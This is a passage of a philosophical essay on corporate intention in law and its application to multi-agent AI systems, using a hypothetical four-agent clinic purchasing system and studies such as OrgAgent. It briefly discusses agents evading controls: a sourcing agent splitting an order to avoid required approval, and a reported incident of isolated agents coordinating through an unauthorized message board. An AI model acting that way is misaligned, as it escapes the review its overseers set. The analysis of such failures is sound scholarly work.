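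*Meridian* also has nothing like French's policy test. Koo's scheme served none of Meridian's policies, and he misused his authority to carry it out. For the purpose of giving notice, it makes sense to say that Meridian knew about the shares, but on French's account it didn't intentionally help to take over the New Zealand company.

A lecture published by Lincoln's Inn (2018) credits *Meridian* with displacing the older search for a company's "directing mind and will." Lord Hoffmann said in *Meridian* that there is no such thing as the company as such, "only the applicable rules." If he was right, a judge can misapply the rules for attributing knowledge to a company, but there is no further fact about the company's mind to get wrong.

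Later courts took the idea that attribution depends on its purpose further. In the *Bilta* case, directors had used a company to defraud the tax authorities, and its liquidators sued them. The directors replied that their dishonesty was the company's own, so it could not sue over a fraud to which it was a party. The UK Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2015. As Leow explains, the court held that a state of mind can be the company's for one purpose but not for another. This is a reasonable way to decide who should pay, but it would be a strange way to describe an intention, because whether a person intended to cheat the tax authorities doesn't depend on whom she later sues.

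Lawyers have also criticized this approach, and a post from the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2021) calls it unpredictable. Leow objects that if attribution is only a fiction, courts could just as well attribute to a company a stranger's acts or a director's knowledge of how he brushes his teeth. She argues that a company acts when people exercise the powers it has allocated or delegated to them. Citing French as well as List and Pettit, she treats these as real acts of a group agent. On this view, whether an act or state of mind is the company's can't depend on the lawsuit. Dishonest directors wouldn't escape liability under her rule, because a company can know about a breach of duty without consenting to it. Leow's view fits better with the idea that companies have their own intentions, but her test covers only who had the power to act, so it doesn't replace French's requirement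 that a policy explain what they did.

### Corporate culture

If an offence requires intention, knowledge or recklessness, Part 2.5 of Australia's Criminal Code attributes that state of mind to a company that expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorized or permitted the offence. Prosecutors can prove authorization or permission through the conduct of the board or a senior manager. They can also look beyond individuals and show that the company had a culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance" (quoted in Elise Bant, *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, 2025), or that it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. The Code defines corporate culture to include attitudes and practices as well as policies and rules. The culture may exist in the company generally or only in the part where the offence took place.

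Suppose a haulage company's handbook forbids drivers to falsify their rest records. At one depot, the timetable leaves no time for rest. The managers give the best routes to drivers who are never late, and older drivers show new ones how to fill in the missing hours. When a driver falsifies his record, the company cites its handbook in its defence. Under the Code, the court can still find that the depot's practice tacitly authorized what the handbook forbids. The handbook is evidence for the company, but it is weaker because the depot has never disciplined anyone for breaking it. The court can also consider whether the driver reasonably expected a senior manager to approve, which is close to asking what rules people at the depot really accept.

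Some of the four verbs in the provision describe better evidence of intention than others. If the managers *directed* drivers to falsify their records, the company plausibly has a plan to deceive the inspectors. But a culture can *lead to* false records even if the managers set the timetable without thinking about rest. On Bratman's account, such a company doesn't intend the false records, just as the lender, which would have been content with honest sales, didn't intend its officers to exaggerate incomes. The Code still allows the court to attribute intention to the company. Prosecutors have rarely relied on these provisions, so judges have said little about where toleration ends and authorization begins.

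### Inferring intention from what a company does

In a 2016 article, the American law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposed that juries infer a company's mental states much as they infer an individual's. Jurors can't observe a defendant's thoughts, so they consider what she did and the circumstances in which she did it. If she bought poison, hid the bottle and lied about it, they may conclude that she meant to kill. Under Diamantis's proposal, jurors would reason the same way about a company as a whole, without first finding an employee who had the guilty state of mind. For example, a manufacturer might receive tests showing that its paint is toxic, take the warning off the tin and move its complaints line to an office that keeps no records. Jurors could infer that it intended to conceal the danger, even if a different department did each of these things.

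This method would sometimes mislead a jury about the company. The complaints line might have moved because the lease ran out, and a designer might have dropped the warning to make room for a new logo. Jurors would need to know how the three events were connected before treating them as parts of one plan. They would need to know this about an individual's acts too, but those acts come from a single mind, whereas the people in a company's different departments might never have spoken to each other.

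Bant argues in her theory of Systems Intentionality that a company's systems of conduct, policies and practices both reveal its state of mind and constitute it. Systems exist to produce coordinated conduct, so a company that runs one at least intends that conduct. Whether it also intends the results depends on the details of the system. Bant also presumes that a company knows the critical features of its systems, because the systems would otherwise work only by coincidence. A company that claims to have made a mistake must therefore prove it.

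Bant's main example is a cook. Someone who follows a cake recipe shows that she means to bake a cake, even if a food processor beats the eggs or a helper carries out the steps correctly while believing they will ruin the cake. But if the cook keeps producing pancakes and never corrects her method, Bant concludes that the cook means to make pancakes, whatever recipe she claims to be following. Similarly, a haulage company that went on producing false records could not rely on its handbook. Bant agrees with French that employees' private motives usually don't affect the company's intention, and she cites his paper on Mount Erebus for the idea that a company's response to harm helps us understand its choices.

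Bant recognizes that courts *infer* the cook's state of mind from what she does, but can only *construe* a company's conduct objectively because a company has no natural mind. The cook might have decided to bake a cake before she opened the recipe book, and she would still have had that intention if the oven had broken. Her use of the recipe is therefore evidence of an intention that exists apart from it. The example supports the claim that a system can reveal an intention, but not the claim that a company's system constitutes one.

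Repetition can also make a side effect look like an aim, as when the home insurer kept refusing refugee families without realizing it. Bant can avoid saying that the firm intended to exclude them by considering the result separately from the conduct, but a court would then need to know more than how often the result occurred.

### The college that removed its safeguards

The High Court of Australia considered a case of this kind in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). A vocational college offered courses that the government funded through a loan programme. It had safeguards against enrolling people who were unsuitable or didn't realize they were enrolling, and against keeping them enrolled until it could claim their fees. The college knew about these risks but removed the safeguards when it changed its enrolment process. Sparke Helmore's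 *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability* reports that the judges unanimously found the college had engaged in unconscionable conduct, which consumer law forbids.

Two of the seven judges, Gordon and Edelman, separately used reasoning like Bant's to find that the college had acted knowingly and intentionally. Gordon wrote that corporations "'think' and act through systems." Edelman held that one could prove a company's state of mind without identifying a responsible individual whose mental state was also the company's.

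The case supports Bant's theory less firmly than some early reports suggested. Pursuit's *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* reported that the whole court had found that corporations think and act through their systems. Bant later claimed only that two judges had endorsed such reasoning, and that two others had arguably supported Gordon's analysis. Edelman's version is also narrower than Gordon's. He referred to systems built with the authority of senior people, whereas she accepted that a system might develop as a practice. Bant worries that Edelman's condition would let a company disown long-standing malpractice because its senior officers hadn't noticed it. She would say that a company has adopted a practice if it trains staff in it and rewards them for it. This seems right, and it helps distinguish a company's practice from a few employees' private scheme.

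The judgment leaves it unclear how much the college intended. The college removed the safeguards on purpose, but according to Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct*, its conduct was unconscionable even without evidence that the decision makers wanted students to suffer. If the college would have been just as happy to fill its courses with willing students, enrolling unwitting ones was only a foreseen result of what it intended, like the scratch in Harman's parking example. If it had changed its methods whenever unwitting students tried to leave, there would be a much better case that it intended to keep them.

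### Whether a court's finding is a finding of fact

Velasquez warned that the law can ascribe intention to anything. If a parliament enacted that a ship intends whatever its captain intends, courts would convict ships of intentional crimes, but the convictions would not be evidence that ships have intentions. Section 250 and the special rule in *Meridian* are open to this objection because lawmakers and judges, aiming to make the law effective, chose whose conduct or knowledge would count. In the Tesco case, Lord Reid said that once the facts are known, it is a question of law whether someone counts as the company or merely as its servant.

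Bant replies that courts commonly treat companies' states of mind as facts, just as they do with people. One of her authorities is *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), in which Lord Justice Bowen said that the state of a man's mind is as much a fact as the state of his digestion. But Bowen had to consider the minds of directors who had issued a misleading prospectus, so the case doesn't show that a company has a state of mind in addition to theirs.

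A better reply is that evidence about the company can refute some of these ascriptions. The college could have defended itself by showing that a software fault had switched off its safeguards and that staff had restored them as soon as they found out, whereas no discovery about a ship could refute what the imaginary statute ascribes to it. If a court finds that no such fault and repair occurred, it has learned something about how the college works. Findings about a corporate culture can be factual in the same way, at least when they concern what managers encouraged and punished.

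Even so, a finding of intention can rest on facts and still depend on a legal definition, as a finding of insolvency does. Edelman wrote that the law "treats" a company as acting and intending as though its system were a natural person, which describes an as-if intention. Velasquez could accept everything the court found about the enrolment process and say that the judges had then decided to call it an intention. A court may also find that a company intended something it did by accident, because the law presumed intention and the company had lost the records it needed to prove a mistake. A judge's account of what a company changed, and how it responded when things went wrong, is therefore better evidence of its intentions than the verdict.

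## Roles and orchestration rules in multi-agent AI systems compared with a decision structure

When a company buys a machine, one employee may write the request, another find a supplier, a third approve the cost and a fourth pay. A company can now give all four jobs to AI agents that work under assigned roles and fixed rules. These roles and rules closely resemble the decision structure French described. But French was writing about companies staffed by people, so what his argument implies about AI agents must mostly be inferred.

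### How a multi-agent system works

A multi-agent AI system consists of several AI agents that divide a task and exchange messages or files. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe each agent as a language model surrounded by two kinds of software, a harness and a scaffold. The harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, runs a loop in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the result and plans again. It turns the model's text into actions and can hold an action until someone approves it. The scaffold gives the model access to tools, files and memory. Reid and colleagues don't count a system without the loop as an agent, so a "reviewer" that reads one order and returns one word would be only a step in a program.

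A developer who combines several agents gives each a role assignment: the instructions, tools and permissions that define its part. The instructions usually come in a system prompt, which the model receives before any request. The developer also needs orchestration rules to determine which agent acts next, who checks whose work and when an output counts as final. In some systems, a central agent assigns work to specialist agents and all of them share a workspace. In others, each agent keeps its own records and has access only to those and what the other agents send it.

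Modelling multi-agent systems on companies goes back to MetaGPT and ChatDev, two 2023 systems that divided software development among agents with specialized roles. Paperclip, a project released in 2026, is advertised as orchestration for "zero-human companies".

AI agents are hard to describe without words such as "plan" and "approve". Reid and colleagues use such words, but explain that an agent "plans" when it produces output that people would associate with planning if a human had produced it. They don't mean to imply "understanding, intent, or moral agency". One can therefore say that an agent approved an order and leave open whether it intended anything.

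### Four agents that buy supplies

Suppose a chain of veterinary clinics uses four agents to buy its supplies. The intake agent turns each clinic's request into a specification. The sourcing agent searches suppliers' catalogues and picks an offer. The reviewer approves or rejects any order above 5,000 dollars. The ordering agent, which alone has access to the chain's bank account, pays the supplier and files the confirmation. All four can read and add to a shared record of stock, suppliers and past orders. Their system prompts all begin with the same goal of keeping the clinics supplied at the lowest total cost.

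A clinic asks for an autoclave, a machine that sterilizes instruments with steam. The sourcing agent finds a new one for $6,400 and a refurbished one for $5,900. The refurbished machine needs a $900 service contract, which brings its cost to $6,800, so the agent picks the new one. Because the price is above $5,000, the order goes to the reviewer. The reviewer finds in the shared record that the clinic's old autoclave has broken down twice this year, and approves the order. The ordering agent then pays. If the reviewer had rejected the order, the case would have gone back to the sourcing agent. The program closes any case that reaches twelve messages without a purchase.

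Most of this has a counterpart in French's account:

| Part of the purchase system | Nearest counterpart in French |
|---|---|
| Role assignments | Positions on the organization chart |
| Message routing | Lines between the positions |
| Approval of orders above $5,000 | Procedural test |
| Goal in the system prompts | Policy test, if the goal is a policy |
| Shared record | Staff reports and precedents |
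| Limit of twelve messages | No clear counterpart |

The chart and the procedural test apply easily to multi-agent systems. An approval from the intake agent would not authorize the autoclave, just as a geologist's enthusiasm could not commit Gulf to the cartel. The shared record contains the facts about the old machine on which the approval depended, so it provides what French needed to attribute a belief to the company.

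The message limit is different because it makes an outcome final whether or not the agents have settled anything. Suppose the sourcing agent and the reviewer exchange objections about the warranty until the twelfth message, and the program closes the case. The clinic gets no autoclave, although no agent decided to refuse it one. When a board meeting runs out of time, by contrast, the board has usually decided nothing and the item stays on the agenda. French could compare the closed case to the vote in which Gulf's executives mixed up two resolutions, since that result was also valid without being intended, although the executives, unlike the agents, did vote.

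In the purchase system, one language model may fill all four positions on the chart. If the chain replaces that model with a newer one, all four positions change occupants at once. The replacement tests whether decisions depend on the structure or on whoever fills the positions, and few companies ever undergo such a severe test with their own staff.

### Whether a system prompt's goal is a policy

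The goal of keeping the clinics supplied at the lowest total cost resembles a company policy. The agents received it from someone else, but that alone doesn't make it a mere instruction, since most employees also receive their company's policies from people they have never met. For the lender's debt limit, the difference between a policy and words in a manual was whether it affected later decisions.

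The goal seems to have such an effect, since it was the reason the sourcing agent added the service contract to the price of the refurbished autoclave. The chain could check this by changing the goal to the fastest delivery and running the same request again. If the refurbished machine could arrive tomorrow and the new one in three weeks, the system should choose the refurbished one. A single pair of runs would prove little, because language models can give different answers to the same prompt, but a hundred runs with each goal would be good evidence. Nobody could rerun the vote on the uranium cartel under a different Gulf policy, so French's claim that a policy explains a decision is easier to test on the agents than on the companies he wrote about.

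It is less clear that the goal is as stable as a policy. Suppose a clinic adds to its request that money is no object and it wants the best autoclave available. A purchasing clerk who accepts a policy of keeping costs down would ask who had authorized the exception. If the sourcing agent orders the most expensive machine, the goal was only an instruction that the next one replaced. If the agent treats the clinic's remark as a preference and still compares total costs, the goal is working more like a policy. The goal's presence at the start of every case doesn't settle this, since the harness supplies the same text each time.

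A company's board can amend the company's policies under the company's own rules, but in the purchase system only the chain's managers can change the four agents' goal. If the managers belong to the decision structure, the goal is plausibly a policy of the whole chain, and the agents help to carry it out. If the structure includes only the agents, the goal may still guide them as a policy would, but they have no procedure for adopting or abandoning it.

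### OrgAgent

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *OrgAgent*, tested agents arranged in a three-layer hierarchy like a company's. In the governance layer, agents titled chief executive, chief technology officer and chief operating officer plan the work and choose which kinds of specialist will do it. In the execution layer, a drafter writes an answer and, depending on the plan, a reviewer may criticize it and a specialist may help. In the compliance layer, one agent writes the final answer in the required form, and another checks the format without reasoning about the task.

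Wang and colleagues compared this hierarchy with a single agent and with a "flat" arrangement, in which nearly all the same agents discussed the task as equals. They used three benchmarks. MuSR has questions about long stories such as murder mysteries, and MuSiQue has questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes some questions that can't be answered from the passage. The MuSR scores are percentages of correct answers, and the others are F1 scores, which measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one.

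| Benchmark | Model | Single agent | Flat | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | GPT-5 mini | 51.3 | 50.3 | 69.0 |
| MuSiQue | GPT-OSS-120B | 38.0 | 48.4 | 57.6 |
| MuSiQue | Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 | 14.6 | 32.6 |
| MuSR | GPT-5 mini | 29.0 | 62.5 | 64.8 |
| MuSR | GPT-OSS-120B | 50.7 | 69.0 | 59.5 |
| MuSR | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3 | 37.4 | 34.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | GPT-5 mini | 31.3 | 28.8 | 63.4 |
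| SQuAD 2.0 | GPT-OSS-120B | 26.6 | 31.1 | 63.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9 | 28.2 | 44.8 |

The hierarchy did best in seven of the nine comparisons, but on MuSR the flat arrangement beat it with two of the three models. Llama's score of 32.6 on MuSiQue is unreliable, with a standard deviation of almost 15 points between runs. The hierarchy processed 46 to 79 per cent less text than the flat arrangement but far more than the single agent, including about seven times as much on SQuAD 2.0 with GPT-5 mini.

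More computation can raise a group's score without any benefit from collaboration. In *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore propose dividing a group's performance by the best performance of a single agent with the same total budget, and counting a gain from collaboration only if the result is above 1. OrgAgent doubled the single agent's score on SQuAD 2.0 with GPT-5 mini, but the single agent had a much smaller budget, so the result doesn't establish a gain by this measure. The hierarchy's advantage over the flat arrangement is more convincing because the hierarchy used less computation.

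Some of the improvement may also come from wording. If the correct answer is "Paris" and an agent writes "It happened in Paris", the answer is right, but its F1 score is only 0.4 because just one of its four words matches. An arrangement that ends with an agent whose only job is to fit the answer to the benchmark could therefore raise the score without improving comprehension of the passage. The flat group also included that agent, but only as one of several contributors.

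Even a real gain would show only that the structure affects what the system produces. French's account requires this effect, because a chart that made no difference could not help explain a decision. But rearranging a library's shelves can also make books faster to find, and the shelves have no aims. In OrgAgent, the aim of answering correctly came from Wang and colleagues, and the agents all worked on the same question, so the scores can't distinguish an aim of the group from the aims of its members. A poor score doesn't count against intention either, since a committee can fully intend something it does badly. The flat group's better results on MuSR don't mean that it intended to solve the mysteries more than the hierarchy did.

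The results for SQuAD's unanswerable questions are closer to evidence about intention. The single agent never declined to answer one, and the flat group declined at most 3 per cent of the time. When the hierarchy chose its own way of working, it declined between 19 and 37 per cent of the time, depending on the model. This hardly amounts to a policy of not guessing, because the hierarchy still answered well over half of the questions that had no answer, and Wang and colleagues report nothing to suggest that the system treated those answers as lapses.

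### Assigned roles and what agents do

A developer's list of roles is the official structure of a multi-agent system. Like a company's organization chart, it may not match the structure that operates in practice. Fan and colleagues make a related distinction between what a designer fixes in advance, such as the organizational structure, and what happens once the agents start exchanging information.

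Even when agents keep to their roles, the same structure can work differently with different models. In OrgAgent, the governance layer chose among six kinds of worker for each job. On SQuAD 2.0, it assigned the drafting to the subject-knowledge worker about nine times in ten when running on GPT-5 mini or Llama, but to the logical-reasoning worker about three times in four when running on GPT-OSS-120B. Because the organization chart was the same for all three models, the records of the runs are needed to tell which worker did what.

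Agents also depart from their roles. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined 1,642 records of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks. Working with human experts, they sorted the failures into fourteen kinds, grouped under poor system design, misalignment between agents and inadequate checking of results. Disobeying a role accounted for 1.5 per cent of the failures, and disobeying the task's requirements for 11.8 per cent. In one ChatDev run, an agent ended a discussion without the consent of the agent playing the chief executive, although the role descriptions put the chief executive in charge.

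The low figure for role disobedience mildly supports reading a system's structure from its prompts. But the figure is a share of failures, and agents can also step outside their roles without causing a failure. If the ordering agent corrected a wrong part number that the sourcing agent should have caught, it would have exceeded its role, but the clinic would have received the right part. The figures may also be out of date, since the models that agents run on have improved quickly.

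Several papers from 2026 show that the fourteen kinds of failure are incomplete. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorts failures into 65 types, and 63 per cent of the failures it collected from the software site GitHub belong to types with no counterpart among the fourteen. It notes that the older list draws finer distinctions about coordination between agents, which is the part most relevant to roles. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) considers agents that keep private records and may serve different people or firms. Some of the older kinds, such as losing the shared conversation's history, can't occur there, while others become more acute. If a supplier used its own agent to negotiate with the clinics' sourcing agent, the clinics would face this situation, and it would be unclear where the decision structure ended.

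A further difficulty is that every agent can perform its assigned step without achieving the step's purpose. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that produced a confident probability estimate, although the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another arrangement, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. The paper suggests that it may be possible to predict from a system's design which failures it is prone to, but it bases this on a few cases.

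The purchase system's reviewer could fail in the same way. If it has approved every order for six months, it might be checking them carefully or not at all, like the credit committee that approved every account at the furniture maker. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, give two reasons for concern. Agents tend to reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently, and agents that run on similar models tend to share the same weaknesses. If the sourcing agent mistakes a catalogue price in Canadian dollars for one in American dollars, a reviewer on the same model may well make the same mistake.

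The chain can test the approval step by giving the reviewer some orders that it ought to reject, such as a second autoclave for a clinic that received one last week. If the reviewer rejects them and the ordering agent doesn't pay, the step is part of the operative structure. The purchases alone would be weaker evidence, because a finished product can look right even when one of the agents responsible for it failed at its job. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) traces security flaws to particular agent roles in software that had run correctly and passed its tests.

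In some multi-agent systems, nobody has written the organizational chart. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) tests adaptive systems, which learn during training how their agents should work together, and notes that the same method can produce different patterns of collaboration because of the training data and chance. Agents may also find ways of working together that their developers did not provide for. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an incident in which supposedly isolated agents coordinated through an unauthorized message board.

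Danley's dilemma about whether French means the official structure or what actually happens therefore applies to AI systems too, though the evidence is often better. A log can preserve every message the four purchasing agents exchange, whereas nobody records what a sales director tells a clerk on the phone. But a log covers only the channels its designers knew about.

### Fourie's use of French

Fourie discusses both French and AI, but he doesn't apply French's argument to AI systems. He classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. He cites French only as a defender of the view that a corporation is a collective agent. He considers AI only under the two combinations that are individual and non-human, and calls both controversial. He takes seriously the possibility that the law might one day treat an advanced AI system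 as an agent, but thinks it unlikely that any AI technology meets the standard for moral agency.

Fourie doesn't ask whether several AI agents with roles and procedures could together be an agent. His typology has room for them, because he counts as non-human everything except human individuals and groups of human individuals. By inference from his definitions, the purchase system would belong with the corporation among the non-human collectives, but that wouldn't show that it has intentions. He separates legal from moral agency so that one can discuss an AI system's legal standing without supposing that it is a moral agent.

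Fourie also reports that Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros think an agent must maintain itself as living things do, and conclude that today's language models are not agents. If they are right, the four purchasing agents are not agents, despite their name, and anyone extending French's argument would have to address whether a structure made up of such parts could still intend anything.

French held that Gulf would have joined the cartel intentionally even if one of the three executives had no reason for voting as he did. If an organization can act for a reason when one member has none, it can presumably do so when four have none, provided that its policy still guides what they do. A critic could reply that four lines of a spreadsheet could compare two prices, apply the limit of 5,000 dollars and send an order, yet hardly anyone would say that the spreadsheet intended to save money. French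 would need to explain what the purchase system has that the spreadsheet lacks.

### What the philosophical positions imply

On French's 1979 account, buying the autoclave was intentional. The order went through the authorized procedure, the goal of low total cost took the place of a desire, and the comparison of $6,400 with $6,800 supplied the belief. The simplest reading attributes the purchase to the chain of clinics, which has a bank account, a board and a policy on costs, and uses software to fill some of its roles. French's account gives less support to the claim that the four agents form a second organization with an intention of its own.

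Under the planning theory he adopted in 1996, what happens after the approval matters more. Suppose the supplier cancels the order. If the sourcing agent looks for another autoclave that fits the same space, while the intake agent tells the clinic to keep sending its instruments to a neighbouring branch, the system is acting like someone who still intends to get an autoclave. If the program had marked the case as complete when the ordering agent paid, and nothing responded to the cancellation, there would be little reason to speak of a plan. The search for a replacement is also the best answer to the critic with the spreadsheet, because a spreadsheet cannot look for other means to the same end.

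Functionalists would look at the same behaviour and at how it changes under pressure. List and Pettit's conditions seem easy to meet, because the shared record represents how things are, the goal motivates the system and the agents can act on both. But the pattern of behaviour might reveal an aim that isn't in the prompts. Suppose the sourcing agent responds to a run of rejections by splitting a $7,000 order for surgical gloves into two orders of $3,500, neither of which needs approval. If this happens only when the reviewer has been strict, we can best predict the system's behaviour by assuming that it will get the clinics their supplies by whatever route is open, and that it treats the approval rule as an obstacle rather than a policy. Jørgensen and colleagues' formal test could then be used to assess whether the four agents count as one agent.

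Reductionists can respond in two ways, depending on whether the individual agents have intentions. If they do, "the system intends to buy an autoclave" may just summarize those intentions, since the sourcing agent intends to find a machine and the ordering agent intends to pay for it. If they don't, the sentence must be shorthand for what some people intend, or it is false. Suppose the intake agent habitually describes equipment in words from one manufacturer's brochure, so that this manufacturer's products always fit the specification best. The clinics then buy everything from that firm, though no agent or manager had that aim. A reductionist should say that nobody intended this, as with the six managers and the deceptive advertisement.

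Velasquez would regard the system's intention as only an as-if intention, and those of its four agents as well unless they are conscious. In his view, Gulf's intention was metaphorical too, but it depended on the real intentions of three executives. The four agents may have no real intentions, so he would have to look for one among the people outside the system, perhaps in whoever asked for the autoclave.

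Ludwig's proxy account explains why the purchase is the chain's even if no agent intended it. People at the chain accept an arrangement under which the ordering agent's payment counts as the chain's own. Strudler would add that being on the chart doesn't make the four agents members of a group, because he requires members to have a connection to the group's aims that an agent without a will can't have.

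Bratman's theory of institutions gives the most definite answer. The managers who set up the purchase system can be the kernel, and the four agents need not share the managers' policy of following the chain's procedures. If the procedure results in a decision to buy the autoclave, and the chain makes its other plans fit that decision, the chain intends to buy it. This could be true even if the clinic's request came from an automatic fault report and no person at the chain yet knew the old machine had broken down.

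## Hard-coded rules and rules that agents follow

The managers of the veterinary chain may accept the rule that the reviewer must approve any order above $5,000 without their four purchasing agents accepting it, or even following it. If a program blocked every unapproved payment, the agents' conduct would fit the rule even if none of them considered it.

### Behaving in line with a rule

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what it takes to follow a rule and not just behave in line with one. Suppose a pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. If she is following the rule "add 2", she should write 12 next. But her five numbers also fit the rule "add 2 up to 10, then add 3", which makes the next number 13.

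Saul Kripke turned remarks like these into a sceptical argument in 1982. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains his main example. Someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", where

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and otherwise 5.

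Her past sums fit quus as well as they fit plus, so the sceptic asks what makes 125 the right answer for her and 5 the wrong one. She might reply that she once learned a general instruction for adding, but the sceptic can reinterpret that instruction too. She might instead say that she is disposed to give the sum, to which Kripke has three objections. First, nobody is disposed to give any answer when the numbers are too long to read in a lifetime. Second, a man who always forgets to carry answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19, and 28 would be correct if his dispositions determined his rule. Third, a fact about what someone will answer does not establish what she should answer, as a rule does.

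The argument seems to imply that nobody means anything by any word, a conclusion Kripke called "insane and intolerable". In the solution he attributed to Wittgenstein, no fact about the woman alone makes it true that she is adding, but other people can count her as adding if her answers agree with theirs often enough.

The same doubt arises about the ordering agent. Suppose that for six months it has paid only approved orders, none of them above $40,000. This record fits both the chain's rule and a rule that exempts orders above $40,000 from approval. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies Kripke's argument to language models in this way because they learn from a finite number of past uses. But the argument is just as strong against a human clerk with the same record, so it gives no reason to think that clerks follow the rule and agents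 don't. The chain could test for the $40,000 exemption by submitting an unapproved order for $50,000, but it could never rule out every alternative rule.

### What following a rule requires

Following a rule requires being able to make a mistake by its standard, as someone doing addition does when they forget to carry. Machines go wrong too, so following a rule must also require something else. Pettit (2023), in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, compares it to the way an air conditioner controls a room's temperature. The air conditioner keeps the temperature within limits when hot air comes in, though it may break down. A person who follows a rule has similarly fallible control over her own conduct, but she exercises it consciously and on purpose.

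Someone who follows a rule treats it as a reason for what she does. Boghossian (2005), in *Rules, Meaning and Intention*, holds that we can then assess her conduct against a commitment she has accepted. A gambler who bets on red because black has come up five times is reasoning badly, but he may be applying his own rule correctly. Reiland, in *Rule-Following II*, explains that a disposition alone isn't enough for rule-following, because it determines what a person will do but can't guide her or make her conduct rational from her own point of view.

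An agent can treat a rule as a reason without thinking about it every time. Pettit imagines a cowboy who ambles behind his cattle, singing, and intervenes only if one of them strays. Similarly, a clerk who processes orders out of habit still follows the approval rule if an unsigned order for $9,000 would make her stop.

Following a rule cannot always depend on an intention to follow it. Boghossian considers someone who intends to answer every email as soon as it arrives. To act on this intention, she has to notice that an email has arrived and infer that she should answer it. In making this inference, she follows a rule of logic. If following that rule also required an intention, she would need a further inference to apply that intention, and so on without end. People therefore operate by many rules they have never formed an intention about, so it is no objection to an AI agent that it does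 the same.

Wilfrid Sellars described a case between a mechanism and an agent that deliberately follows a rule. Auerbach's *Sellars on Following a Rule* quotes a 1974 passage in which Sellars discusses behaviour that shows a pattern because of selective reinforcement, not because of an intention to produce the pattern. This seems to describe much of what language models do. A model rewarded during training for waiting for permission may wait for the reviewer because of that training, without treating the approval rule as a reason to wait.

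Wittgenstein also connected rules with correction. According to Pettit, he thought that a person goes by a signpost only where there is a custom of using signposts, and that people teach such customs through examples, agreement, rejection and encouragement. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) concludes that a machine can produce the same results as addition without following the rule, because following it requires a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. This condition seems too easy to meet, since people can evaluate a pocket calculator's answers. To follow a rule, an agent must presumably also respond to correction, and sometimes correct itself or others.

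### The approval rule in three forms

The chain could implement its approval rule in three ways. A payment program outside the agents could block any payment above $5,000 that the reviewer hasn't approved. The chain could instruct the agents in their prompts not to make such payments. Or the agents could adopt the rule themselves and have the power to amend it. The table's last column is an inference from French's and Hart's accounts.

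| Form of the rule | Can an agent break it? | Can an agent cite it as a reason? | Could it serve as a recognition rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code outside the agents | Not through that software, but it may find a way round | Only as an obstacle, unless it also knows the rule | Yes, if people at the chain treat the result as settling what the chain has ordered |
| Instruction in the prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the agents use it to tell valid orders from invalid ones |
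| Rule the agents adopt or amend | Yes, unless someone turns it into code | Yes, and it can cite the vote too | Yes, but a further rule must settle who may amend it |

*Institutional AI* (2026) distinguishes regimentation, which makes forbidden acts impossible, from enforcement, which relies on monitoring and sanctions. The payment program uses regimentation, but the sourcing agent can still avoid review by splitting a large order in two. If the agent knows only that large payments fail without an approval code, it can give that as its reason for asking the reviewer, just as someone might fetch a key because a door is locked.

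An agent can also correct itself in response to code without treating anything as a standard. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026), three agents delivered food, medicine and security to the districts of a simulated city. If an agent tried to move to a district that wasn't connected to its own, the simulator reported the error so that the agent could choose again. An agent can correct this kind of mistake about what it can do without having any view about what it ought to do.

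French's procedural test requires a rule that makes something count as the organization's decision. *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (2026) describes such rules as constitutive norms and distinguishes them from regulative norms, which restrict behaviour. For example, a constitutive norm might make any text that passes review count as validated knowledge. The approval rule is both kinds of norm, because it forbids unapproved payments and makes an approved order count as the chain's. The payment program can block unapproved payments by itself. It can also change an order's status to "approved", but that change makes the order count as the chain's only because managers, suppliers and the bank treat it that way.

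If the rule is only in the prompts, the ordering agent can break it by paying too soon, or cite it when the sourcing agent urges it to hurry. A good test of whether it uses the rule to recognize valid orders would be to have the sourcing agent claim that the reviewer "is fine with this one". If the ordering agent looks for the reviewer's own message before paying, it is distinguishing a real approval from an apparent one.

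The prompt's wording won't settle every case. An autoclave might cost $4,900 plus $500 in tax, and the rule doesn't specify whether tax counts. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) cites Wittgenstein's point that almost any conduct fits a rule under some interpretation, so following a rule also depends on a practice of accepting some applications and rejecting others. The agents would have such a practice if the reviewer asked to see orders like this one and the ordering agent then sent it similar orders. But if each new case starts from the same prompt with no record of earlier ones, the agents have only the prompt's wording to guide them.

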